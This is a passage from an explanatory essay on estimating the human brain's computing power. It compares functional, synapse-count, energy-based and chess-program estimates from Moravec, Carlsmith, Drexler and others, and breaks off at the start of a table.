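| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 1,233 grams | 82% | 13 million |
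| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 154 grams | 10% | 450 million |
| Everything else | About 1 billion | 1% | About 120 grams | 8% | About 8 million |

A gram of cerebellum contains about 35 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. At 10,000 operations per second per neuron, that gram would need 4.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and 1,500 grams would need 7 × 10^15. For hearing, 10^8 neurons at the density found in the cortex weigh about 8 grams, which gives 1.3 × 10^10 operations per second per gram.

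| Starting point | Per neuron | Whole brain by neuron count | Per gram | Whole brain by mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (all its neurons, 0.16 grams) | 10 | 10^12 | 6 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil's 0.1%) | 1,000 | 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Cerebellum (Texas model) | 10,000 | 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^15 |

When scaled by mass, the estimates from vision and hearing agree to within about a factor of two. This would support Moravec's preference for mass, but the agreement depends on Kurzweil's 0.1% figure and disappears if the far smaller nuclei of the brainstem and midbrain do the auditory processing.

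The cerebellum's figure is an outlier whether scaled by neuron count or by mass, because it comes from simulating cells. If Figure's network for controlling a robot's movement, at 2 × 10^10 operations per second, did the whole job of the cerebellum instead, each cerebellar neuron would account for 0.3 operations per second. The total for the brain would then be 3 × 10^10 by neuron count or 2 × 10^11 by mass, at least 5,000 times less than Kurzweil's figure. The true total is surely higher, since the cerebellum does far more than balance and move a body. But this method can't corroborate an estimate from another region when its results from the cerebellum alone range from 3 × 10^10 to 7 × 10^15, depending on what the program does and how one scales it.

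### Dividing the total among functions

One way to avoid a single scaling ratio is to estimate perception, planning and movement separately and add the results:

whole-brain figure = cost of perception + cost of planning + cost of movement + cost of everything else

Each part then has its own rate of computation per gram, which avoids assuming that the rate is the same for planning as for edge detection. But this method requires a program that does each part's job, or at least a sound estimate of that part's share of the tissue.

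James Albus, one of the founders of the theory of the cerebellum, proposed a design for minds and robots that suits this kind of accounting. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) arranges control in levels. At each higher level, commands change about a tenth as fast, perception takes in about a tenth as much detail, and plans reach about ten times as far in space and time. A low level might adjust a joint many times a second while a higher one decides every few seconds where to walk. *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, a set of slides by Albus on the human brain, puts planning and the control of behaviour in a frontal hierarchy, and attention, grouping and classification in a posterior one.

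Turning such levels into a budget requires a further assumption about how much work each decision takes. Suppose that every decision costs the same at every level and that each level makes a tenth as many as the one below. The total is then:

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 1.11 times the cost of the lowest level

Movement takes 90% of the computation and planning takes almost none. But if each decision needs ten times as much computation as one on the level below, because it involves comparing more options or using more memory, every level uses the same amount. If each decision needs a hundred times as much, the top level uses most of the computation.

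In Figure's robot, the network that interprets images and instructions runs far less often than the movement network, but each run takes nearly 200,000 times as many operations, so it uses more than 99.9% of the combined total. Movement takes up a much larger share of the human brain's tissue, since the cerebellum alone has 10% of the brain's mass and 80% of its neurons.

The share of computing power assigned to each brain region depends on whether tissue is measured by neuron count or by mass. If the whole brain's computing power is 10^14 operations per second, allocating it in proportion to neuron count gives the cerebellum 8 × 10^13 and the cortex 2 × 10^13. Allocating it by mass gives the cerebellum 10^13 and the cortex 8 × 10^13.

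### How much tissue does a task use?

The shares are uncertain within the cortex too. For the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, Carlsmith starts from a 1995 estimate of 140 million neurons on each side. Newer counts in chimpanzees suggest this may be up to ten times too low, so he allows between 0.3 billion and 3 billion neurons across both sides, or 0.3% to 3% of the brain's total. The chimpanzee counts also differ, since one was 675 million neurons for the whole area and another was 737 million for one side. For all the visual areas together, Carlsmith guesses 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons.

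One of these chimpanzee studies also found that neurons in the primary visual cortex are packed 1.2 to 3.5 times as densely as in the other areas it compared, so this area has a larger share of the cortex's neurons than of the cortex's volume. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, a study of 18 areas, found similar variation in mice, with zones that differ in how neuron number relates to volume.

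Planning is harder to locate in the brain. Researchers associate it mainly with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Estimates of that region's share of the cortex range from less than a tenth to nearly a third, depending on where researchers draw its boundary and what they measure. Planning a route also uses memory and a sense of place, which involve other regions.

Some authors assume what share of the brain a task uses instead of deriving it from anatomy. Drexler assumed that recognizing speech uses at least 0.1% of the brain's capacity and that translating uses 1%, which gives scaling ratios of at most 1,000 and about 100. Moravec assumed that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, a share that made Moravec's retina estimate fit the chess computer Deep Blue. Moravec called this share plausible, but a tenth or a thousandth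 would have been plausible too.

Drexler had a sensible quantity in mind, "immediate neural activity", which is roughly the part of the brain's current activity that could be contributing to the task. A brain scan can give some indication of it, but active tissue isn't always doing useful work for the task. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two long numbers in one's head, which occupies a lot of the brain but takes a computer a single operation. He considers recognizing objects a fairer test, since brains evolved under pressure to do it well.

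Even for vision, Carlsmith doubts that the share always has a definite value. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The wheelbarrow doesn't do any particular fraction of what legs do, so we can't even say that the fraction is more than a millionth. Likewise, an image classifier may not do any particular fraction of what the visual cortex does.

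### Shared tissue and idle tissue

Recordings from the primary visual cortex suggest that a brain region can have more than one job, which makes it harder to divide the brain by function. When mice run or move their faces, neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the movement. Their response to an identical picture also changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In a study of 307 neurons in monkeys, what the animal saw explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons, and for those it explained about 28% on average. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but some reflects other functions of these neurons.

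Assigning the whole area to vision therefore makes vision's share of the brain too large and the estimate for the whole brain too low. Assigning only the activity that a picture explains risks the opposite error, because vision may depend on signals about movement and position. Adding separate estimates for each job could also count a neuron that takes part in three jobs three times.

Another problem is that adding up every region's peak assumes that all regions work at full capacity at once. A brain needs tissue for every skill it has, including those it isn't using, but a computer can store one program and run another on the same processors. The computer therefore needs only enough operations per second for the busiest moment. Moravec made an allowance of this kind in his 1976 estimate for the visual system, but the size of the saving for the whole brain is unknown. It may be small for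 demanding activities such as driving through traffic while talking, which uses vision, hearing, planning, language and movement together.

People who live without part of their brain give some indication of how much of it is dispensable. A very few people are born without a cerebellum. Some reports describe their intelligence as normal or mildly affected, but other researchers dispute this. The condition often impairs movement and can seriously impair thinking. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe seizures. In a study of 71 such patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 with suitable measurements. The hemisphere was usually diseased before surgery, so these patients may have lost tissue that was already working badly.

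Carlsmith doesn't lower his estimate to account for these cases, because a machine that matches the brain has to do everything the brain can do, and some tasks, such as calligraphy or neurosurgery, probably need the cerebellum. The reduction would also be small compared with the other uncertainties. Leaving out half the brain would only halve the total, whereas scaling by synapses instead of neurons can multiply it by a thousand.

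## Counting neurons, synapses and energy

Structural estimates need no scaling ratio, so they offer a separate check on the functional range of 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second.

### Moravec's switching count

Moravec made an early count of this kind in the same essay as his first vision estimate. He wanted a measure of computing that would apply equally to a nervous system and a machine. If a device can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states in t seconds, its computing power by his definition is:

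log2 N ÷ t bits per second

A device whose next state is certain scores zero. Moravec treated each neuron as a switch that either fires or doesn't and can change once per millisecond. He took the nervous system to have 40 billion neurons, all free to switch independently, which gives:

40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

For the PDP-10, he counted the instructions it could execute next and the memory locations each could use. After allowing for different sequences of instructions that lead to the same result, he got 8.5 million bits per second. The brain was therefore a few million times as powerful, close to the factor of 1.6 million he had found from vision.

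The agreement means little, because Moravec counted individual switches in the brain but whole instructions in the computer. He pointed out that a processor built from 100,000 devices that each change state in 100 nanoseconds would reach 10^12 bits per second if someone rewired it for every new task. Measured that way, the brain was only 40 times as powerful as a computer of the 1970s.

The brain's score is also too high, because neurons rarely fire close to 1,000 times per second. A neuron that fires once per second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so its next state is nearly certain. The general form of the measure, which allows for unequal probabilities, gives about 11 bits per second for each neuron, or 10^12 bits per second for 86 billion neurons.

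### One operation for each synaptic signal

For his estimate based on synapses, Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 signals per second each and got 10^16 signals per second. In a 1999 estimate that Carlsmith cites, Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also allowed for the information in each signal, which he put at 5 bits:

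10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 and treated it as an upper bound. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so he thought the true requirement might be much lower. He used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower bound. Like Moravec, he thought evolution might have optimized the retina more thoroughly than the rest of the brain, which would make the 10^14 figure too high.

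In comments published in 1998, Anders Sandberg estimated the brain's computing power by counting links between groups of neurons. The cortex appears to consist of columns of about 100 neurons, with each column representing one unit of information. Sandberg estimated that there are 10^8 columns and assumed that each connects to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second.

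All four estimates use signalling rates that now look too high. The last column of the table recalculates them at one signal per second.

| Estimate | Connections | Signals per connection per second | Original total | Total at one signal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Sandberg's columns | 10^14 | 100 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
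| Bostrom (5 bits per signal) | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |

The best evidence for low firing rates comes from the energy that spikes use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003, in a paper Carlsmith cites, that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even when he used assumptions that understate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. At 1.8 spikes per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but researchers who search for active neurons tend to miss the quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire.

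With realistic firing rates, the estimates based on synapse counts fall from above the range of the functional estimates to its upper part. The two methods then agree better than the original figures suggest, though this still depends on counting one operation per signal.

Moravec rejected Sandberg's method altogether. He replied that the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts fit together. He argued that the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it". The same objection applies to his own count from the 1970s.

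### Energy per nerve impulse

Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its power supply. A nerve impulse changes the voltage across an axon's membrane, and the cell must use energy to restore it. Dividing the available power by the energy needed to move an impulse one millimetre gives the total distance the brain's impulses can travel in a second.

On an insulated axon, the impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. The membrane stores charge as a capacitor does. Merkle estimated the capacitance of one gap and the insulated stretch beside it at 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the voltage that drives the impulse at 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half its capacitance multiplied by the square of the voltage:

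½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre

Merkle took the brain's consumption to be 25 watts and allowed 10 watts for useful computing:

10 watts ÷ (5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre) = 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second

Merkle converted this distance into synapse operations using the time people take to recognize an image, about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal travels about 100 millimetres and passes at most 100 synapses, because each synapse delays it by a millisecond. That is at most one synapse per millimetre, so the limit is also about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. From this limit, his synapse count and his lower retina-based range, he concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

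The conversion is the weakest step. It is based on a single path through the brain, but a real axon branches and delivers the same impulse to thousands of synapses, many much less than a millimetre apart. Allowing for this would raise the limit, but Merkle also left out the energy that synapses use.

Lennie's figures allow a more complete calculation. He estimated that a spike in the cortex uses a total of 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that carries energy in cells, or about 2.5 × 10^-10 joules. Ten watts would therefore power 4 × 10^10 such spikes per second across the brain. If each spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the brain can handle 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 synaptic signals per second, which is 5 to 50 times below Merkle's limit. This estimate is rough because it applies the energy use of a cortical spike to the whole brain.

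### Traffic between neurons

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and the same could be true of brains. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard TEPS test, a computer builds a large network of points and searches it, and its score is the number of connections it follows each second.

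Nobody can run the test on a brain, but the brain is a network, and a spike crossing a synapse is much like following a connection. Grace multiplied 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The record holder in 2015, the Sequoia supercomputer, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this measure, the brain was about as powerful as Sequoia at the low end of the range and about 30 times as powerful at the high end.

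AI Impacts, which published Grace's estimate, also converted it into FLOP/s. The supercomputers in its comparison performed about 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The conversion adds little evidence about the brain, because it multiplies an estimate based on a synapse count by a ratio that reflects how engineers design supercomputers. A brain could easily do far more communication per unit of arithmetic than a supercomputer does. The original TEPS figure is more useful because it estimates the brain's communication, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

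### What pushes the count up

Estimates rise far above 10^16 calculations per second when they include what happens inside neurons. In 2005 Kurzweil gave an upper figure of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality. He started from about 10^16 synaptic events per second, assuming that each connection is used every five milliseconds. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between signals in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. If each connection carries one signal per second instead, 1,000 calculations per signal gives 10^17.

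Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered copying a particular brain in software. They distinguish a simulation, which has only some of a system's properties, from an emulation, which has all the relevant ones. An emulator for an old computer has to track the bits in its memory but can ignore the electricity in its circuits. Nobody knows which properties of a brain an emulator could ignore, so they estimated the computing power for several levels of detail. Three of these matter most here:

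| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in many parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | The concentrations of chemicals in those parts as well | 10^25 |

These are rough figures. Carlsmith notes that the first doesn't fit the method behind the others, which would give 10^19 operations per second from 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per synapse at each step and 1,000 steps per second.

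Much of the increase comes from updating every part at every step, even where nothing has happened. A program that updates 10^14 to 10^15 synapses 1,000 times per second needs 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, even at one operation per update. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, it needs 10^13 to 10^15. The difference reflects how the programmer writes the simulation as much as how complicated the synapse is.

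In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s by including computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. How much to trust this figure depends on whether a program would need to repeat those computations to match the brain's abilities.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate allows for more detail than one operation per signal but stops well short of tracking chemicals. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program therefore has to reproduce the signals, and can leave out or summarize whatever else goes on inside. His calculation has two main parts:

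| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOPs for each arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Total for synapses, FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |
| FLOP/s for one neuron to determine when it fires | 100 | 10^6 |
| **Total for 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

The low figure for a synapse is the usual single addition. The high figure covers effects that a single addition misses. For example, ion channels open and close over several milliseconds after a spike arrives, and Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs to reproduce this.

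The low estimate for computing whether a neuron fires is one simple operation every 10 milliseconds, of the kind used in artificial neural networks. The high estimate is about 120 FLOPs every tenth of a millisecond and comes from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through the neuron's membrane. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich falls between them, reproducing many known firing patterns with 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Using it for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^15 FLOP/s.

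The two totals are equal, even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, because Carlsmith counted computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but counted the computation that determines whether a neuron fires at every time step. Paul Christiano suggested to him that a program could instead collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and compute all its spikes for that period at once, which would lower the total for neurons.

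Carlsmith estimates that learning adds between less than 1 and 100 FLOPs for each arriving spike. Many of the physical changes involved are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small outgrowths that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses. Computing an adjustment for each channel could require well over the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

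Carlsmith also considered signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect whole groups of cells, but it can take several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also seem to take part in some computations. In zebrafish, one type appears to track whether the animal's actions are failing and to trigger a change in behaviour. Carlsmith judged that such mechanisms would add little, since most are slower or less precise than spikes. He relied heavily on the view of most computational neuroscientists that they are secondary, and acknowledged that this view could partly reflect what their instruments can measure.

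This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, with the right software, to match the brain's abilities, and he saw an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. These are personal judgements by someone trained in philosophy, and he warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

He found the arguments for a lower estimate stronger than those for a higher one. Neurons often act in groups. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, so a program might track those variables instead of individual cells.

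The V100 graphics processor shows how far a count of parts can overestimate computing power. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 FLOP/s the chip can perform. Counting the brain's neurons may not overestimate its computing power in the same way, since nobody knows whether neurons are more like transistors or larger units.

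### How complicated is one neuron?

The case for a much higher figure rests mainly on dendrites. In the simplest models, dendrites just pass signals to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites can also fire spikes, and in one set of recordings from living rats, these were 5 to 10 times as common as ordinary spikes. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful.

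Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of a dendrite limits how much computation it can add. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and a final operation that determines whether the neuron fires takes 10 more. If 10 branches instead each add up 100 inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP operation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOPs. Because dendrites branch like trees, there can't be more of these extra operations than there are inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if a program skips synapses that receive no spike, because the branches may still need updating at every step.

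David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured a neuron's complexity differently in a 2020 preprint, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. They fed random input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the nearest millisecond. A network with seven layers, each with 128 channels, predicted the spikes almost perfectly and accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage.

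Carlsmith calculated that running this network takes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his own range.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response to an incoming signal depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed their effect from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to predict its output. This is evidence that dendrites can make a neuron's output hard to predict. But the size of the network that predicted the full model neuron is only an upper limit on the size needed, and the researchers thought a much smaller one might exist.

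*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), by Aaron Spieler and colleagues, describes a smaller network that matches the same model neuron. It has a few slowly fading memory variables and combines inputs in two stages. It uses fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the original network had millions. If a program uses each number for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, it needs about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^18 for the brain. The better design therefore reduced the estimate by a factor of about 1,000 in two or three years, with no new knowledge of the neuron.

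The remaining figure is still above Carlsmith's range, and human neurons may be harder to predict than those of rats. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Segev and London, compared detailed models of human and rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024). The human neurons had more complicated responses, mainly because of their larger, more branched dendrites and the properties of their NMDA receptors. But pyramidal neurons are among the brain's more complex cells. Most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have only about four inputs each, so multiplying the computation for one pyramidal neuron by 10^11 overstates the total.

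None of these studies shows that the brain uses the complexity. A hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, even though predicting one may take a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the question directly by training a single living neuron on a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that a neuron can do the work of a sizeable network. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the training would succeed.

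### The cost of erasing information

Physics offers a ceiling of sorts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

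An ordinary FLOP erases information because it turns two numbers into one. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could perform about 10^21 FLOPs per second. Running Beniaguev's network for every neuron would take twice that. If the brain's computing is at all like ordinary arithmetic, most of the arithmetic in those networks must be unnecessary.

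The principle doesn't strictly limit how many FLOPs a computer needs to match the brain, because some hard computations erase no information. For example, factoring the product of two primes loses no information, since multiplying the primes gives the product back. Yet factoring one 240-digit product took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. In theory, a brain that avoided erasing bits could do more than 10^21 FLOPs' worth of work per second.

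Several physicists told Carlsmith that the brain is very unlikely to compute without wasting energy. Engineers find it extremely hard to build machines that do, and the brain's warmth, noise and reliance on drifting chemicals make it a poor candidate. A single spike in the cortex releases at least 10 billion times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. Christiano was confident that the brain uses at least 10 molecules of ATP to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second, it would perform at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That argument depends on the efficiency of the brain's machinery and very little on Landauer's principle.

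### Which details a program has to copy

Critics of functional estimates say that they leave out most of what biologists know about neurons. Defenders, like Moravec in his reply about microtubules, doubt that a program has to copy that detail. Bostrom expected that simple standard units could replace neurons. He also expected that by the time researchers could build a working brain from such units, they could replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needed less computing power.

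A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions illustrates the defenders' argument. The flow of ions through its dendrites and cell body seems to multiply using logarithms. Simulating those ions in detail would take a great many operations, but a program that only has to produce the same result can multiply directly.

Research on the circuit that controls a crab's stomach supports both sides. About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of a similar circuit, very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm, so a program doesn't need the exact values to reproduce it. But Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do.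 A model that reproduces one rhythm can therefore still lack something the animal needs.

The successes of simple models may also be unrepresentative, because they come from circuits whose function researchers already understand. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet by 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. This failure shows that researchers can learn little from a wiring diagram about which details matter, but it doesn't support a high estimate, because computing power was not the main obstacle.

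Neuroscientists who disagree about how much biological detail a brain model needs often start from different defaults. Some start with a simple model and want evidence before adding to it, while others start with the full biology and want evidence before leaving anything out. Too little is known about most of the brain for either side to provide the evidence the other wants. Estimating computing power also requires knowing how much computation each detail takes to reproduce, since a detail can matter and still take little.

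A synapse that changes easily soon loses old memories, while one that resists change learns slowly. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that real synapses avoid this problem through several chemical processes that interact at different speeds. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 by adding 30 extra variables to each connection of an artificial network. The network became better at keeping old skills while it learned new ones, and it took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

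## Comparison with machines that do human tasks

When a program does a task as well as a person, the computing power it uses is clearly enough for that task. Counting neurons or synapses cannot establish this. The uncertain step is again estimating what share of the brain a person uses for the same task. Anatomy gives some guidance on this for seeing and hearing, but almost none for chess, which Moravec used to support his estimate.

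### Deep Blue and Kasparov's efficiency

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match of six games. Moravec rated the machine at 3 million MIPS and compared it with his figure for the brain:

3 million MIPS ÷ 100 million MIPS ≈ 1/30

He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to the "strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, the two players applied roughly equal computing power to the game, and their near-equal results fitted the estimate from the retina.

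Nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency, however. Moravec got the 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's rating by the estimate he wanted to test, so the two were bound to agree. Dividing by the 10^13 estimate from *Mind Children* instead gives about a third, and it is not much harder to believe that a champion can use a third of his brain for chess. Because chess can't use more than the whole brain, the match could have counted against an estimate below 3 × 10^12, but only if chess at that level needs as much computing as Deep Blue used.

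Deep Blue's rating also depends on what one counts. Its special-purpose chips examined 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's history page *Deep Blue*. Moravec's 3 million MIPS is the speed a general-purpose computer would need to do the same work, at 15,000 instructions per position. He put the machine's general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS, while IBM gives 11.38 billion FLOP/s. Multiplied by 30, these three ratings put the brain at 9 × 10^13, 3 × 10^10 and 3 × 10^11 operations per second. Moravec used the 3 million MIPS rating, which is the most sensible of the three because the chips did most of the computing, but another programmer might need far more or far fewer than 15,000 instructions to judge a position.

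The match also lasted only six games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning it doesn't mean Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. According to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best machine's rating didn't pass the best human's until 2006.

### Better chess on slower machines

Chess players have Elo ratings, which use past games to predict future results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available game points. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850.

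In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how slow a computer could be and still play at that level with a modern program. He used Stockfish 8, which searches through possible moves as Deep Blue did but spends less time on bad ones. He slowed the program by limiting how many positions it could examine, then simulated 10,000 matches between the full program, the slowed versions and a series of older programs. He used old benchmarks to convert the limits into MIPS. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop computer from 1994.

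That figure is 44,000 times less than Moravec's rating for Deep Blue. If Kasparov's efficiency was 1/30, the whole brain's computing power comes to about 2,000 MIPS, only twice Moravec's estimate for the retina. If the brain instead has 100 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency was about one in 1.5 million.

The test has weaknesses. The slowed program played other programs, not people, and Hippke gave the simulated old machines more memory than they would have had. He estimated the error in his conversion to MIPS at under 50%. These weaknesses don't come close to explaining a factor of 44,000. In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he estimated that Stockfish 8 would be rated about 3,000 on an ordinary desktop computer from 1997, the year of the match. A player with that rating should score about 70% against one rated 2,850.

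Some newer chess programs choose good moves without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes one with 270 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it learned from 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Its rating was lower against other programs, and online ratings for fast games aren't on the same scale as Kasparov's.

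The network reads about 80 symbols that describe the board and one possible move. At two operations per parameter, and with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, the total is:

2 × 270 million × 80 × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 operations per move

Another network, BT4 from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, scores every move in a single run. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4 as having 15 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, with one input for each of the 64 squares. A transformer of that shape with the usual proportions has about 190 million parameters, so a move takes about 2.4 × 10^10 operations. The paper calls BT4's play grandmaster-level without search. BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2,100, but a player at that level is well short of a grandmaster, so the wins are only modest evidence of grandmaster-level play.

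In the 1997 match, each player had about three minutes per move. The table gives the number of operations each program needs for one move, and the estimate of the brain's computing power assuming that chess uses one-thirtieth of the brain and the program spreads its work over three minutes.

| Program | Operations per move | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, by Moravec's rating | 5 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 |
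| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^11 |
| BT4 without search | 2.4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^9 |
| Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level | 1.2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^9 |

These programs aren't equally strong, but differences in strength can't explain why the estimates span a factor of more than 40,000. The computing power needed to play chess depends mainly on the algorithm. Deep Blue had enough to play Kasparov on level terms, but later programs showed that far less would do. A future program might need even less.

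Kasparov's brain is probably not an efficient chess computer either. He could consider at most a few positions per second and relied on recognizing patterns, using tissue that evolved for other purposes. Carlsmith doubts that the neural resources people use to play noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go have any simple relation to the computing power programs need to play them. Recognizing objects and understanding speech are fairer tasks for comparing brains with machines.

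### Drexler's three comparisons

Eric Drexler compared AI systems for such tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He wanted to know whether a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, has more raw capacity than a human brain. For each task he estimated the share of the computer that a program needs to work at human speed, and the share of the brain's current activity that would go into the same task. Then:

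number of brains the computer is worth = share of brain ÷ share of computer

Speech recognition gives the highest number. The Chinese company Baidu's Deep Speech 2, from 2015, needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe one person talking, or a millionth of the computer. Drexler took the cortex that handles sounds and their meaning to be at least 1% of the brain, and supposed that transcription would need a tenth of it, or 0.1% of the brain:

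0.001 ÷ 0.000001 = 1,000

The computer then has the computing power of 1,000 brains, which puts one brain at 10^12 FLOP/s. The other two comparisons work the same way. They use Google's Inception network, which could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people, and Google's translation system, which by some reports was approaching human quality. The last column of the table gives the share of the brain at which Drexler's conclusion would fail.

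| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Assumed share of brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Share that would put the brain at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
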